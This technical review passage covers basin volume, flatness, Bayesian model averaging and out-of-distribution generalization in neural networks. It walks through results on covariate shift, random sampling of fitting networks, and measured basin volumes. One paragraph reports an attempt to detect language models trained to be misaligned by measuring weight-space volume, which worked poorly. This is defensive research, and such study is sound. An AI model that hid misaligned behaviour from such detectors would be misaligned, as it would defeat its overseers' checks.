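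Each new example raises the free energy by exactly the negative log-probability that the Bayesian average assigned to it beforehand. The expected loss on example n + 1 is therefore about L + λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is close to L + λ/n, where L is the best possible loss. For λ = 1,000 and n = 60,000, roughly the values for MNIST, the excess λ/n is 0.017 nats. With d/2 in place of λ, it would be over 15 nats, while guessing at random among the ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3 nats. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) gives the next term of the expansion, −(m − 1)/(n log n), where m is the multiplicity.

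The derivation assumes that example n + 1 comes from the same distribution as the first n. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) states this assumption at the start, along with the condition that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly.

The law also depends on whether predictions are averaged over the posterior. For a single network drawn at random from the posterior, Watanabe derives an excess error of (λ + ν)/n, where ν is a second constant that depends on the model, the data and the prior. In a model without degenerate solutions, both constants equal d/2, so one random draw has twice the excess error of the average. Ordinary training is closer to choosing the most probable parameters, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. The MAP solution has excess error C/n, and Murfet and colleagues note that the constant C is generally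 larger than λ in singular models. In their small ReLU networks, averaging over only the last layers gave lower error than the MAP solution. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that the rank of the Hessian is at most 2λ. They also prove that λ limits the number of distinct loss functions near a best solution, where functions that differ by less than a set amount count as the same. Learning theory uses such counts to bound the difference between training and test error for any training method, not only Bayesian averaging. However, Muta and Imaizumi's bound holds only in a small neighbourhood and down to a minimum resolution, and it assumes that training and test data come from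 the same distribution.

The free energy also determines which solutions dominate the posterior, and it does not depend on how they behave on shifted data. Suppose solutions that rely on colour have λ = 10 and solutions that rely on shape have λ = 12. If both fit the training data equally well, then, ignoring constants, the posterior favours colour by a factor of about n², which is 10⁸ for 10,000 examples. Now suppose a few blue circles in the training set raise the average loss of the colour solutions by 0.01. With 1,000 examples, the posterior still favours colour by about 45 to 1. With 10,000, the extra loss adds up to 100 nats, which far outweighs the volume advantage of colour, so the posterior strongly favours shape. A small amount of evidence against a shortcut can therefore overcome a difference in volume, but only if that evidence is in the training data.

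### An input that never varies in training

A simple model shows why training loss can't determine how well a solution will do on different test data. Suppose the correct output is x₁, which is either +1 or −1, and the model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In training, x₂ is always 0, so the squared loss is (w₁ − 1)². Any solution with w₁ = 1 therefore fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of w₂.

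All these solutions have the same Hessian and the same learning coefficient, ½. They also share a basin, a straight strip along the w₂ axis. Straight lines from any solution reach the whole strip, so even a perfect volume measurement would give the same value for all of them.

At a test point where x₂ = 3, the output is off by 3w₂, so the squared error is 9w₂². The solution with w₂ = 0 has no error. If w₂ comes from a standard normal distribution, the expected squared error is 9, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs zero. More training data of the same kind won't reduce this error, because they contain no information about w₂.

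The direction is flat because the training data don't determine w₂. Other flat directions don't affect the output on any input. In the three-parameter network for circles and squares, doubling w₁ and w₂ while halving v is one such change, whereas moving from the shape solution to the colour solution changes the answer for every blue circle. Both directions are equally flat on the training data and lower λ by the same amount. Telling them apart requires inputs outside the training set or an assumption about which inputs will occur.

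The gradient of the loss with respect to w₂ is always zero, so gradient descent leaves w₂ at its initial value rather than sampling it from the basin. If training also includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks large weights, w₂ moves towards zero and the error at the test point disappears. In this example, OOD error depends entirely on the initialization and the penalty.

A Bayesian average also gives the right answer here, since positive and negative values of w₂ cancel out. This cancellation fails in a nonlinear network. Suppose the output is max(x₁ + w₂x₂, 0), as in a ReLU. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the output is 1 when w₂ = 0, but averaging over a standard normal w₂ gives about 1.76, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

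### Bayesian networks under covariate shift

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) found this mechanism in real networks. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that connects them to labels stays the same. Earlier work had tested ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. A Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution on ordinary test images, but surprisingly, it was only 44% accurate on heavily pixelated images, compared with 69% for MAP.

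To find out why, Izmailov and colleagues trained smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate method that took hours on eight processors even for these networks. They kept 90 samples from each run and compared the samples' average prediction with the predictions of a single MAP solution and of an ensemble, which averages ten separately trained networks.

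On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks did better than both a single MAP solution and an ensemble on ordinary test images, but worse than the MAP solution on every type of added noise. On MNIST, a Bayesian convolutional network with one choice of prior fell to the level of guessing on foggy or brightened digits, while the ensemble stayed above 90%. When convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the Bayesian versions were nearly 20 points behind. They did much better on rotated, shifted or stretched digits. In one test on STL-10, a different photo collection, the Bayesian networks beat MAP but not the ensemble.

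Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the damage to unused inputs. Pixels near the border of an MNIST image are black in every training example. If the weights attached to these pixels are independent of all other weights under the prior, their posterior is identical to their prior. Noise in those pixels then passes through random weights. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for any weighted sum of inputs that is constant across the training set, and they extend the proof to convolutional networks, where the inputs are small patches of the image.

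They also tested the explanation directly. Along directions in which the training images hardly vary, the sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions of lowest variance hurt the Bayesian average but barely affected MAP. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of highest variance.

MAP training avoids this problem because weight decay drives an unconstrained weight to zero, its most probable value under the usual prior. Without weight decay, the weight stays at its initial value, as in the two-weight example. Ensembles average MAP solutions, so they are robust for the same reason. Low sharpness can't explain the advantage along these directions, because the training loss is equally flat for every value of the weight. Izmailov and colleagues do suggest that sharpness matters elsewhere, arguing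 that low-density posterior samples are relatively sharp and therefore more vulnerable to corrupted inputs.

The proposed remedy is a prior called EmpCov, which gives first-layer weights little variance along directions in which the training inputs vary little. It improved robustness to most shifts, and on domain shifts it brought the Bayesian networks' performance close to that of the ensembles. But EmpCov on its own helped little for the convolutional network on MNIST. That network also needed a prior constraining the sum of the weights in each filter. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network still did worse than MAP.

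The results change when a shortcut that works in training fails in testing. In Shift-MNIST, a version of MNIST, ten pixels reveal the label only in the training data. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Single MAP solution | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Ensemble of ten | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| Bayesian, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Bayesian, EmpCov prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

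Here the Bayesian average with a Gaussian prior beats the single solution in both architectures. EmpCov doesn't help, because the shortcut pixels vary a lot in training, so this prior allows them large weights. Averaging over the posterior can therefore hurt when an unused input becomes active and help somewhat when a shortcut fails.

The experiments by Izmailov and colleagues are relevant to volume because the posterior weights each region of parameter space by its prior volume as well as its fit. Weighting by volume raised accuracy on ordinary test data but lowered it on many kinds of shifted data, although OOD accuracy usually rises with ID accuracy. However, the experiments compared averages with single solutions, and did not compare networks from larger and smaller basins.

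### How a shift changes the Bayesian error

Linear regression shows what replaces the λ/n law. Suppose the noise in the labels has variance 1. Let J be the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs, which is also the Hessian of the loss, and let J′ be the same average over the test inputs. When every direction has some curvature and n is large, the expected excess loss of the Bayesian average is about

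tr(J′J⁻¹) / (2n)

Without a shift, J′ = J and the trace is d, which gives d/(2n), or λ/n. With a shift, each direction contributes in proportion to the ratio of its test curvature to its training curvature. Directions that are flat on the training data are therefore harmless if they are also flat on the test data, but very harmful otherwise.

For example, suppose the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has such noise, and x₂ varies in training independently of x₁, with mean zero. At a test point with x₂ = 3, the second weight contributes 9/(2n) to the error if the standard deviation of x₂ in training was 1, and 900/(2n) if it was 0.1. The narrower spread makes the loss flatter along w₂ and the basin ten times as large, but it makes this part of the error a hundred times as large. The learning coefficient is 1 in both cases. The example shows that flatness can reflect a lack of evidence about a weight, but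 because it compares two training sets, it doesn't show that the larger of two basins for the same data is worse.

If x₂ never varies in training, J has no inverse and the formula fails. The learning coefficient drops from 1 to ½, so the λ/n law predicts half as much error on ordinary test data. At x₂ = 3, however, the error no longer shrinks with n. With a standard normal prior on w₂, the predictive distribution has the correct mean but is far too wide, which adds about 0.70 nats of error per test point.

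Neural networks need a version of this theory that allows for degenerate solutions. *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different* (Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues, 2007) analyses the Bayesian error in a very general setting and proves an upper bound. Its main finding is that lower-order terms, which can be ignored when the distribution stays the same, become important when it changes. The λ that governs ordinary test error is therefore not enough to determine the error under a shift. The paper also proposes a modified free energy for choosing a model, but this applies to a particular distribution change, so using it requires some knowledge of the test data. A follow-up, *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift* (Yamazaki and Watanabe, 2007), reports experiments that support the theory and observes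 that the model's basis function, the basic form from which it builds its outputs, matters in some cases.

*Posterior Covariance Information Criterion* (2021) presents a way to estimate the error instead of bounding it. The criterion uses one set of posterior samples and covers cases where the likelihood used to fit the model differs from the one used to evaluate it, as when training examples are weighted to resemble the test data. It is asymptotically unbiased for both regular and singular models under mild conditions. Such weights can't represent a kind of input that never occurs in training, so the unused input remains a problem.

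### A bound based on sharpness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, set out to prove that flatter solutions generalize better to shifted data. Their argument has two parts. They first divide the space of possible examples into K cells. Let ε be the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other example in the same cell, and let M be the highest possible loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

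loss on shifted data ≤ training loss + M·D + 2ε + 3M√[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n]

The distance D is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between a cell's share of the training examples and its share of a sample of shifted examples. D is zero if the shift only moves examples within their cells, and 2 if it moves them all into cells that were empty in training. In the second case the bound exceeds 2M, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed M.

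The second part replaces ε with sharpness, which can be computed from the training data alone. Zou and colleagues define sharpness as the trace of the Hessian times the squared length of the weight vector, and prove that ε is at most a multiple of this sharpness plus a remainder. The proof applies to a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. It assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the input inside each cell, and that each cell's worst training example lies close to a point where the loss is lowest. Zou and colleagues extend the result to two simple linear models and say that a theorem for general networks is still missing.

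The circle-and-square network is outside the theorem's scope, but it shows that replacing ε with sharpness can lose the distinction between two solutions. If red and blue circles share a cell, ε is 0 for the shape solution and 4 for the colour solution, so ε separates them correctly, but it uses the loss on blue circles to do so. The two solutions have the same sharpness, so any difference between them would have to come from the theorem's other quantities.

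In the unused-input example, this definition of sharpness is proportional to 1 + w₂², so it is lowest at the right solution, w₂ = 0. But the trace is the same for every w₂, so the preference comes entirely from the length of the weight vector, and weight decay would also favor w₂ = 0.

The bound is also loose. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues use K = 1,000 cells and n = 500 examples, which makes the last term alone about five times M. Reducing that term to a tenth of M would take about 1.25 million examples. They show that their bound is tighter than an older one and, unlike it, doesn't grow with the size of the model. But at these values of K and n, neither the bound nor a comparison of two networks' bounds guarantees anything about the networks' errors.

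Their experiments give more direct evidence. In ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, they trained on 50 examples and then gradually rotated the true weight vector. Stronger penalties went with lower sharpness and lower loss after the rotation. However, the penalty increases the trace of the Hessian, so sharpness falls only because the weights shrink. When the rotation is large, smaller weights also help simply because they bring predictions closer to zero. Once the true weights point the opposite way, a model that learned the training rule perfectly has four times the squared error of one that always outputs zero.

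The other experiment used RotatedMNIST, in which each domain contains digits rotated by a different angle. Zou and colleagues trained small networks with four methods and six random seeds each, leaving out one angle at a time. For held-out angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, flatter solutions tended to have higher OOD accuracy. This is evidence for the predicted direction in real trained networks, but the shift was mild because training included angles on both sides of the missing one. The comparison also mixes training methods, after rescaling their sharpness values to match, and doesn't adjust for ID accuracy, so it can't show whether sharpness helps predict OOD accuracy once ID accuracy is known.

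## Random sampling of networks that fit the training data

According to the volume hypothesis, training finds networks that generalize because these networks fill most of the parameter space that fits the training data. Alternatively, gradient descent might tend to find them even though they are rare. Random sampling can separate these explanations. If volume is the whole explanation, a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data should do about as well on test data as a trained one. If the trained network does better, something about training other than volume also contributes to generalization.

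### Guess and Check

Chiang and colleagues repeatedly drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until a network fitted the training data, an experiment they called Guess and Check. This procedure samples each kind of solution in proportion to its total volume.

The slides of a talk by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe experiments with LeNet, a small image classifier, using a little over 10,000 parameters. The task was to distinguish two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, given between 2 and 32 training examples. A network of this size can fit the training set and still misclassify 10,000 test images, but the randomly sampled networks that fit the training examples did much better than linear models. They also appeared to match networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each downhill step from a small batch of examples.

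That match depends on how the networks are compared. Chiang and colleagues normalized each layer before calculating the loss, so that larger weights alone couldn't lower it, and compared random and trained networks only within the same range of normalized loss. They say that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most Guess and Check networks have higher losses. But reaching a low normalized loss may be part of what SGD contributes, and comparing only networks with similar losses leaves that out.

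### The effect of a poor starting point

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, identified SGD's initialization as another problem with the earlier comparison. They used SGD and Guess and Check to collect 2,000 LeNets each that fit 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, it averaged 83.6% test accuracy, against 82.8% for Guess and Check. With a standard initialization that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about the same and so made more than four times as many mistakes as SGD.

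This happens because large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly. SGD effectively stops there, with the boundary between the classes still close to some training examples. Guess and Check doesn't have this problem because the scale of each layer's weights doesn't affect the predicted classes.

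Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fit the training data perfectly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. Peleg and Hein conclude that solutions as good as those SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

Varying the size of the network gave more evidence that trained performance can change without a matching change in volume. In LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, extra width made SGD-trained networks more accurate. It barely changed the accuracy of random networks or the probability that a random network fitted the data, which is the share of the space that solutions occupy. Extra depth lowered both the accuracy of random networks and that share, while the accuracy of SGD-trained networks fell or stayed level. Chiang and colleagues had reported that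 width helps random networks too, but Peleg and Hein show that this conclusion reverses under a different normalization of the loss.

Guess and Check can't go much beyond these tiny training sets. Assigning labels by coin flip would fit 32 two-class examples about once in 4.3 billion attempts. With ten classes and 600 examples, random labeling would succeed once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts.

### Why random networks generalize at all

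Even in Peleg and Hein's experiment, random networks were right 82.8% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) offer a theoretical explanation. They study ReLU networks of width W and depth D with weights drawn uniformly from all settings that fit the training data, and they assume that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, can reproduce the true function.

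The large network can contain a copy of the small one in a huge number of ways. The weights in the copy, and those that could carry signals into it from spare units, have to stay near particular values. These make up roughly wWD of the W²D weights, and most of the others can vary freely. Solutions that agree with the small network therefore have a large total volume. Madhow and Wang prove that, with high probability, the share of wrong predictions is at most about wdWD/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. A version of the result holds even when some training labels are wrong.

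The theorem gives no useful guarantee for training sets as small as those in these experiments. For a network with two layers of 64 units and a small network 5 units wide, wWD is already 640, so with 600 examples the bound exceeds 100%. The theorem also covers only test points from the training distribution. In the circle-and-square example, one small network that uses shape and another that uses colour both fit the training data, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either on blue circles.

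### Density estimates by molecular dynamics

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about volume in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They estimated how much of parameter space belongs to each combination of training loss and test performance, rather than waiting for a random network to fit the data. To do this, they used molecular dynamics, a physics method for simulating particles that move under forces, and treated the network's parameters as the particles. Entropy here is the logarithm of volume, so a "high-entropy" state is one that many parameter settings share.

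In many of the models, a typical solution with low training loss, weighted by volume, had test performance similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. The training sets included 40 data points in one task, 730 houses in another, 250 MNIST images and 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. The advantage over SGD was weaker in wider networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough. This is a significant limitation because networks used in practice are usually far wider than the ones tested.

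*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a follow-up by the same group, reports that random sampling has a larger advantage over training in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it does well on test data. Training therefore does worse here than volume alone would predict. The paper proposes that gradient-based training moves the parameters to low loss too quickly and traps them in solutions that don't generalize, much as rapid cooling turns a liquid into glass.

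### Counting binary networks

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data explains the disagreement, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues generally used more. They tested this with 30, 300 and 600 examples from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset with images of ten types of clothing. Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, so volume is the number of networks. The base network had one convolutional layer, 64 hidden units and 75,958 parameters, which gives 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks, or about 10²²⁸⁶⁶. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had 128 hidden units.

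The task is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks that classify A training examples correctly and have test accuracy Q. A random walk through the networks would almost never visit rare combinations of A and Q. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which Wang and Landau introduced in statistical physics in 2001, solves this by making the walk avoid combinations it has already visited often:

1. Start from any network, with the estimate of g set to 1 for every combination.
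2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (between three and nine in most of these experiments) and calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise stay put. The walk always accepts a combination with a lower estimate, but accepts one with a thousand times the estimate only once in a thousand proposals.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at e (about 2.718), and add one to its visit count.
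5. Once the visits are spread almost evenly, typically when every combination has at least 80% of the average count, reset the counts, replace f with its square root and continue.

If the estimates were exactly proportional to the true values of g, the walk would spend equal time in every combination. Similar visit counts therefore suggest that the estimates are close, and smaller values of f then refine them. Pakman and colleagues stopped after taking the square root of f 17 times, which reduced log f from 1 to 2⁻¹⁷.

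To save time, they considered only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a 10-percentage-point range around the peak. They divided this range among four or six overlapping walks, which periodically exchanged networks. Each step required testing a network on the full training and test sets. The longest run took almost a billion steps per walk and 645 hours.

For networks with no training errors, g has a sharp peak at one test accuracy, so a network drawn at random from this group would almost certainly have an accuracy near the peak. The table compares this peak with the average test accuracy of networks trained with SGD, which Pakman and colleagues adapted to binary weights. Each cell lists the peak for random sampling, the SGD average, and the gap in percentage points.

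| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5%, 55.9% (27.4) | 66.6%, 78.3% (11.7) | 75.0%, 81.7% (6.7) |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5%, 46.2% (16.7) | 70.5%, 77.0% (6.5) | 72.9%, 80.0% (7.1) |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9%, 58.0% (27.1) | 68.7%, 83.6% (14.9) | 77.1%, 87.3% (10.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7%, 56.3% (24.6) | 62.1%, 69.4% (7.3) | 67.3%, 75.7% (8.4) |
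| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4%, 49.9% (17.5) | 61.5%, 67.6% (6.1) | 65.6%, 72.4% (6.8) |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4%, 59.0% (25.6) | 62.0%, 76.9% (14.9) | 68.1%, 79.8% (11.7) |

SGD's advantage shrinks a lot between 30 and 300 examples in all six cases. Between 300 and 600, it shrinks in three cases and grows in the other three. The increases may be noise, because they are only about a point, while the spread in SGD's accuracy in those cases is between 2.5 and 6.6 points. But the results don't show a steady decline towards zero, and SGD is still ahead in all six cases at 600 examples.

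Full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step, outperforms random sampling by a wider margin. With 600 examples, it reaches 88.5% accuracy for the base network on MNIST, which doubles the gap to 13.5 points. For the same network and dataset, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rises between 30 and 600 examples for all three networks on MNIST and falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. So the gap in percentage points narrows on MNIST partly because both methods make fewer mistakes with more examples.

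The amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement with Yang and colleagues either. Some of their training sets were also small, including one of 250 MNIST images, which is fewer than Pakman and colleagues used in two of their three settings. Width may also matter. At 300 and 600 examples, the gap to SGD is larger for the wider binary networks than for the base networks on both datasets, which fits the weaker advantage that Yang and colleagues found in wide networks.

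Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that binary weights and moderate network sizes differ from ordinary practice. Their largest network has 151,862 parameters, and 600 examples is 1% of the MNIST training set. Extrapolating to large modern networks would require assuming that the gap keeps narrowing.

### Many small basins or a few large ones

All of these experiments concern total volume. Fan and colleagues point out that the volume hypothesis can hold even if individual minima are small, as long as many of them generalize similarly well. A high total volume for good solutions therefore doesn't imply that a trained network in a larger basin will generalize better than one in a smaller basin.

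Binary networks have no basins in the sense of connected low-loss regions, because their parameters can't change continuously. Their separate parameter settings can only be counted. Testing the claim about basins requires measuring the volume around individual trained networks, as Scherlis and Belrose do.

### The missing test on shifted data

The test images in these experiments come from the same distribution as the training images. No published study appears to have repeated them with test images from a different distribution.

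The three-parameter network for circles and squares shows why the result could be very different. Suppose Guess and Check draws w₁, w₂ and v uniformly between −1 and 1, and accepts a network if it classifies red circles and blue squares correctly, which requires v(w₁ + w₂) > 0. Every accepted network also classifies new red circles and blue squares correctly. But swapping w₁ and w₂ turns any accepted network that classifies blue circles correctly into one that misclassifies them, so exactly half of the accepted volume fails on blue circles. Gradient descent with small steps from random starting points also favours shape half the time. Random sampling would therefore have the same success rates as gradient descent on both kinds of data, but volume would still not predict which networks classify blue circles correctly.

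In their slides, Chiang and colleagues compare two decision boundaries, one with more than 10,000 times the volume of the other. They suggest, as a question for future work, that volume may make image classifiers inherently vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. If so, the most common solutions would do well on ordinary test data but be vulnerable to these alterations.

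The closest existing evidence comes from Izmailov and colleagues' experiments with Bayesian neural networks. Their results are averages over many sampled networks, so they don't show how a typical random solution would perform.

A direct test would require few changes to existing methods. Researchers could evaluate the networks that Guess and Check accepts on rotated digits, or on digits whose colour no longer predicts the label. They would also need to measure accuracy on unshifted test images, because random networks are usually less accurate on those, and a lower score on shifted data might reflect only that difference.

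## Measured volumes of trained networks

Researchers can also train two networks that fit the same data, measure the volume of the basin around each, and check whether the one in the larger basin does better on test data. The experiments so far use small image datasets, artificial problems and one small language model, and nearly all their test data come from the training distribution.

### Poisoned networks

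Ordinary training rarely produces a network that fits its training data and fails badly elsewhere, so researchers have to make one. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) did so by adding wrongly labelled examples. They trained dozens of small networks on 512 MNIST images and used the remaining training images as the wrongly labelled set. All the networks reached about 100% accuracy on the 512 images, but their test accuracy varied widely. The worst ones had much larger Hessian eigenvalues. Wu and colleagues used the product of the largest eigenvalues as a rough inverse measure of volume. This measure separated good networks from bad ones but hardly distinguished networks with similar test accuracy.

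Huang and colleagues measured volumes along random directions instead. They trained their poisoned networks on the loss

(1 − β) × (average of −log p on the training set) + β × (average of −log(1 − p) on the poison set)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The second term rewards wrong answers on the poison set, which comes from the same distribution as the training set. A larger β makes the network generalize worse. On both the swiss roll, an artificial problem with two classes of points in a plane, and the SVHN photographs of house numbers, networks with lower test accuracy had smaller basins. On SVHN, the basins of good networks had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those of bad ones.

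That ratio requires only a small difference in width. The ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had about 270,000 parameters. In that many dimensions, a basin 9% wider in every direction has 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance between the training points and the class boundary. In a poisoned network the boundary runs close to many training points, so a small change in the weights misclassifies them. They then built a problem where a simple circular boundary had to pass close to a ring of red points and a ring of blue points. The networks no longer found the circle and instead learned irregular boundaries that isolated individual red points and stayed away from the more numerous blue ones. Here the better solution was the sharper one, so the link between flatness and generalization depends partly on the data.

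*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* uses wrong labels to compare sharpness with total volume. It treats a network's predictions on the training and test images as its function, and uses Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks, to estimate the probability that random initialization produces exactly that function. In a small fully connected network and in ResNet-50, this probability followed test accuracy closely, and sharpness only loosely. In the small network, the link between sharpness and test accuracy could break down under Adam or Entropy-SGD, a training method that seeks flat solutions, even though test accuracy barely changed. Sharpness also kept falling after the network had fitted every training image and its predictions had stopped changing.

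### Volume over the course of training

Scherlis and Belrose poisoned a ConvNeXt, a convolutional image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They measured the volume of its KL region, where its outputs on 1,024 held-out images barely change. At the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller volume than the normal one, with or without preconditioning. Its volume was also smaller when measured on clean training images, even though the two networks behaved alike on them.

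For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume dropped below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison images diverged strongly. Before that, it had a higher loss than the normal network on the training, validation and poison images. According to Scherlis and Belrose, the poison at first only slowed learning, which also slowed the decline in volume. When networks fit the training data unequally well, the worse network can therefore have the larger volume.

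Volume also fell throughout the training of the language model Pythia 31M, rapidly at first and then more smoothly. By the end, the estimated chance of drawing an equivalent model at random was one in 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Scherlis and Belrose had predicted a decline, because a network that has learned more should take more bits to describe. The result doesn't contradict the flat minima hypothesis, because that hypothesis compares only solutions that already fit the data.

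Scherlis and Belrose hoped that volume might eventually help detect unwanted hidden behaviour. Their organization, EleutherAI, later tested this on language models trained to be misaligned. Volume was a mediocre way to tell these from aligned models, and the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones when noise was added to their weights. In a separate test on spotting anomalous inputs, the better of two volume-based scores reached 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.76 for a method based on the network's activations. EleutherAI said it had no plans to continue this line of research.

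### Networks trained on more data

Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. On MNIST, a fully connected network trained on all 60,000 images reached 97.7% test accuracy, while one trained on 60 reached 67.5%. Both networks fit the 60 images, so one can measure both basins using the loss on those images alone. Fan and colleagues used a loss threshold of 0.1 and repeated the experiment with different initial weights and different selections of images.

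The network trained on 60,000 images had a much smaller basin than the one trained on 60. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. At each dataset size, networks trained on only that much data had larger basins than networks trained on more. The networks trained on more data generalized better, so larger basins went with worse generalization.

The volume estimates may be far off, because sampling random directions mostly measures a basin's narrow axes. But on the 60-image loss surface, the shortest, average and longest distances to the basin's edge were generally all smaller for the network trained on the full dataset, so that network is sharper under random perturbations whatever its true volume. The trends also held with a threshold of 0.01, with larger and convolutional networks, and with SGD instead of AdamW.

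Results were less consistent for the swiss roll and for modular arithmetic (threshold 0.01), where a network gives the remainder after dividing by 97. When the training set was large enough, networks trained on it sometimes had smaller basins than networks trained on even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest there may be many such small basins, with a large total volume. They also note that volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes.

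On the image datasets, when they measured each network on its own training data, the longest distance r to the edge of the basin followed a power law:

r ∝ D^α

where D is the number of training examples and α is negative. The pattern held over three orders of magnitude. The third column of the table is calculated from α.

| Dataset and network | α | r after a thousandfold increase in data | Test accuracy with 0.1% and 100% of the data |
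|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 28% of original | 67.5%, 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 55% | 70.5%, 99.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | 8% | 63.9%, 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 10% | 19.7%, 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 20% | 23.0%, 75.5% |

The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 parameters, so shrinking its basin to 28% of its width in every direction would reduce the volume by nearly 130,000 orders of magnitude. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks were more accurate and their basins shrank less. Fan and colleagues speculate that a suitable architecture makes the loss surface of a small dataset more like that of the full distribution.

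The exponent α depends heavily on how one measures the basin. For the fully connected MNIST network, lowering the threshold to 0.01 changed α from −0.18 to −0.26, and not scaling directions to the size of the weights changed it to −0.09. The law also doesn't help find a better solution on a small dataset, because it describes only the solutions that training already finds there.

### Optimizers, batch sizes and random seeds

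When the training data stayed the same, Fan and colleagues usually found that networks in larger basins were more accurate. On MNIST, smaller batches produced both larger basins and higher test accuracy, in agreement with Keskar and colleagues. SAM, which minimizes the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the parameters, also reached larger basins than AdamW alone, but its gains in accuracy were modest. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 67.8% with 60 training images and from 97.7% to 97.8% with all 60,000. The largest gains were on the swiss roll with little data.

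Ordinary SGD was an exception. Its basins on MNIST were generally smaller than AdamW's, but its test accuracy was slightly higher, at 97.9% with the full dataset.

Fan and colleagues also trained 50 networks that differed only in their initial weights. They did this with 1,000 and 11,000 MNIST images, and with 50 and 800 swiss roll points. The relation between volume and accuracy was noisy, and its strength depended on the problem and the amount of data. They suggest that volume matters most when the dataset is large enough to represent the distribution but networks still differ in accuracy. In these experiments, volume gave only limited help in choosing among networks trained in the same way, which people often need to do in practice.

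### Delayed generalization on modular arithmetic

Modular arithmetic is a standard task for studying grokking, or delayed generalization. Fan and colleagues trained networks on about a third of all possible sums and extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data). Training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose and basin volume fell, both by large amounts. The volume fell steadily, even while test accuracy was still flat. With the same data and optimizer, the solution that generalized better had the smaller basin. Longer training alone doesn't explain this, since extra epochs on MNIST barely changed volume or accuracy.

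*Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) proposes that memorizing solutions fill a broad region because a network can memorize separate sums in a huge number of ways. In this account, the general solution's weights have less freedom because it combines waves that have to cancel precisely. The explanation concerns algorithmic tasks, and according to the paper, flat solutions may still be more robust in tasks such as image recognition.

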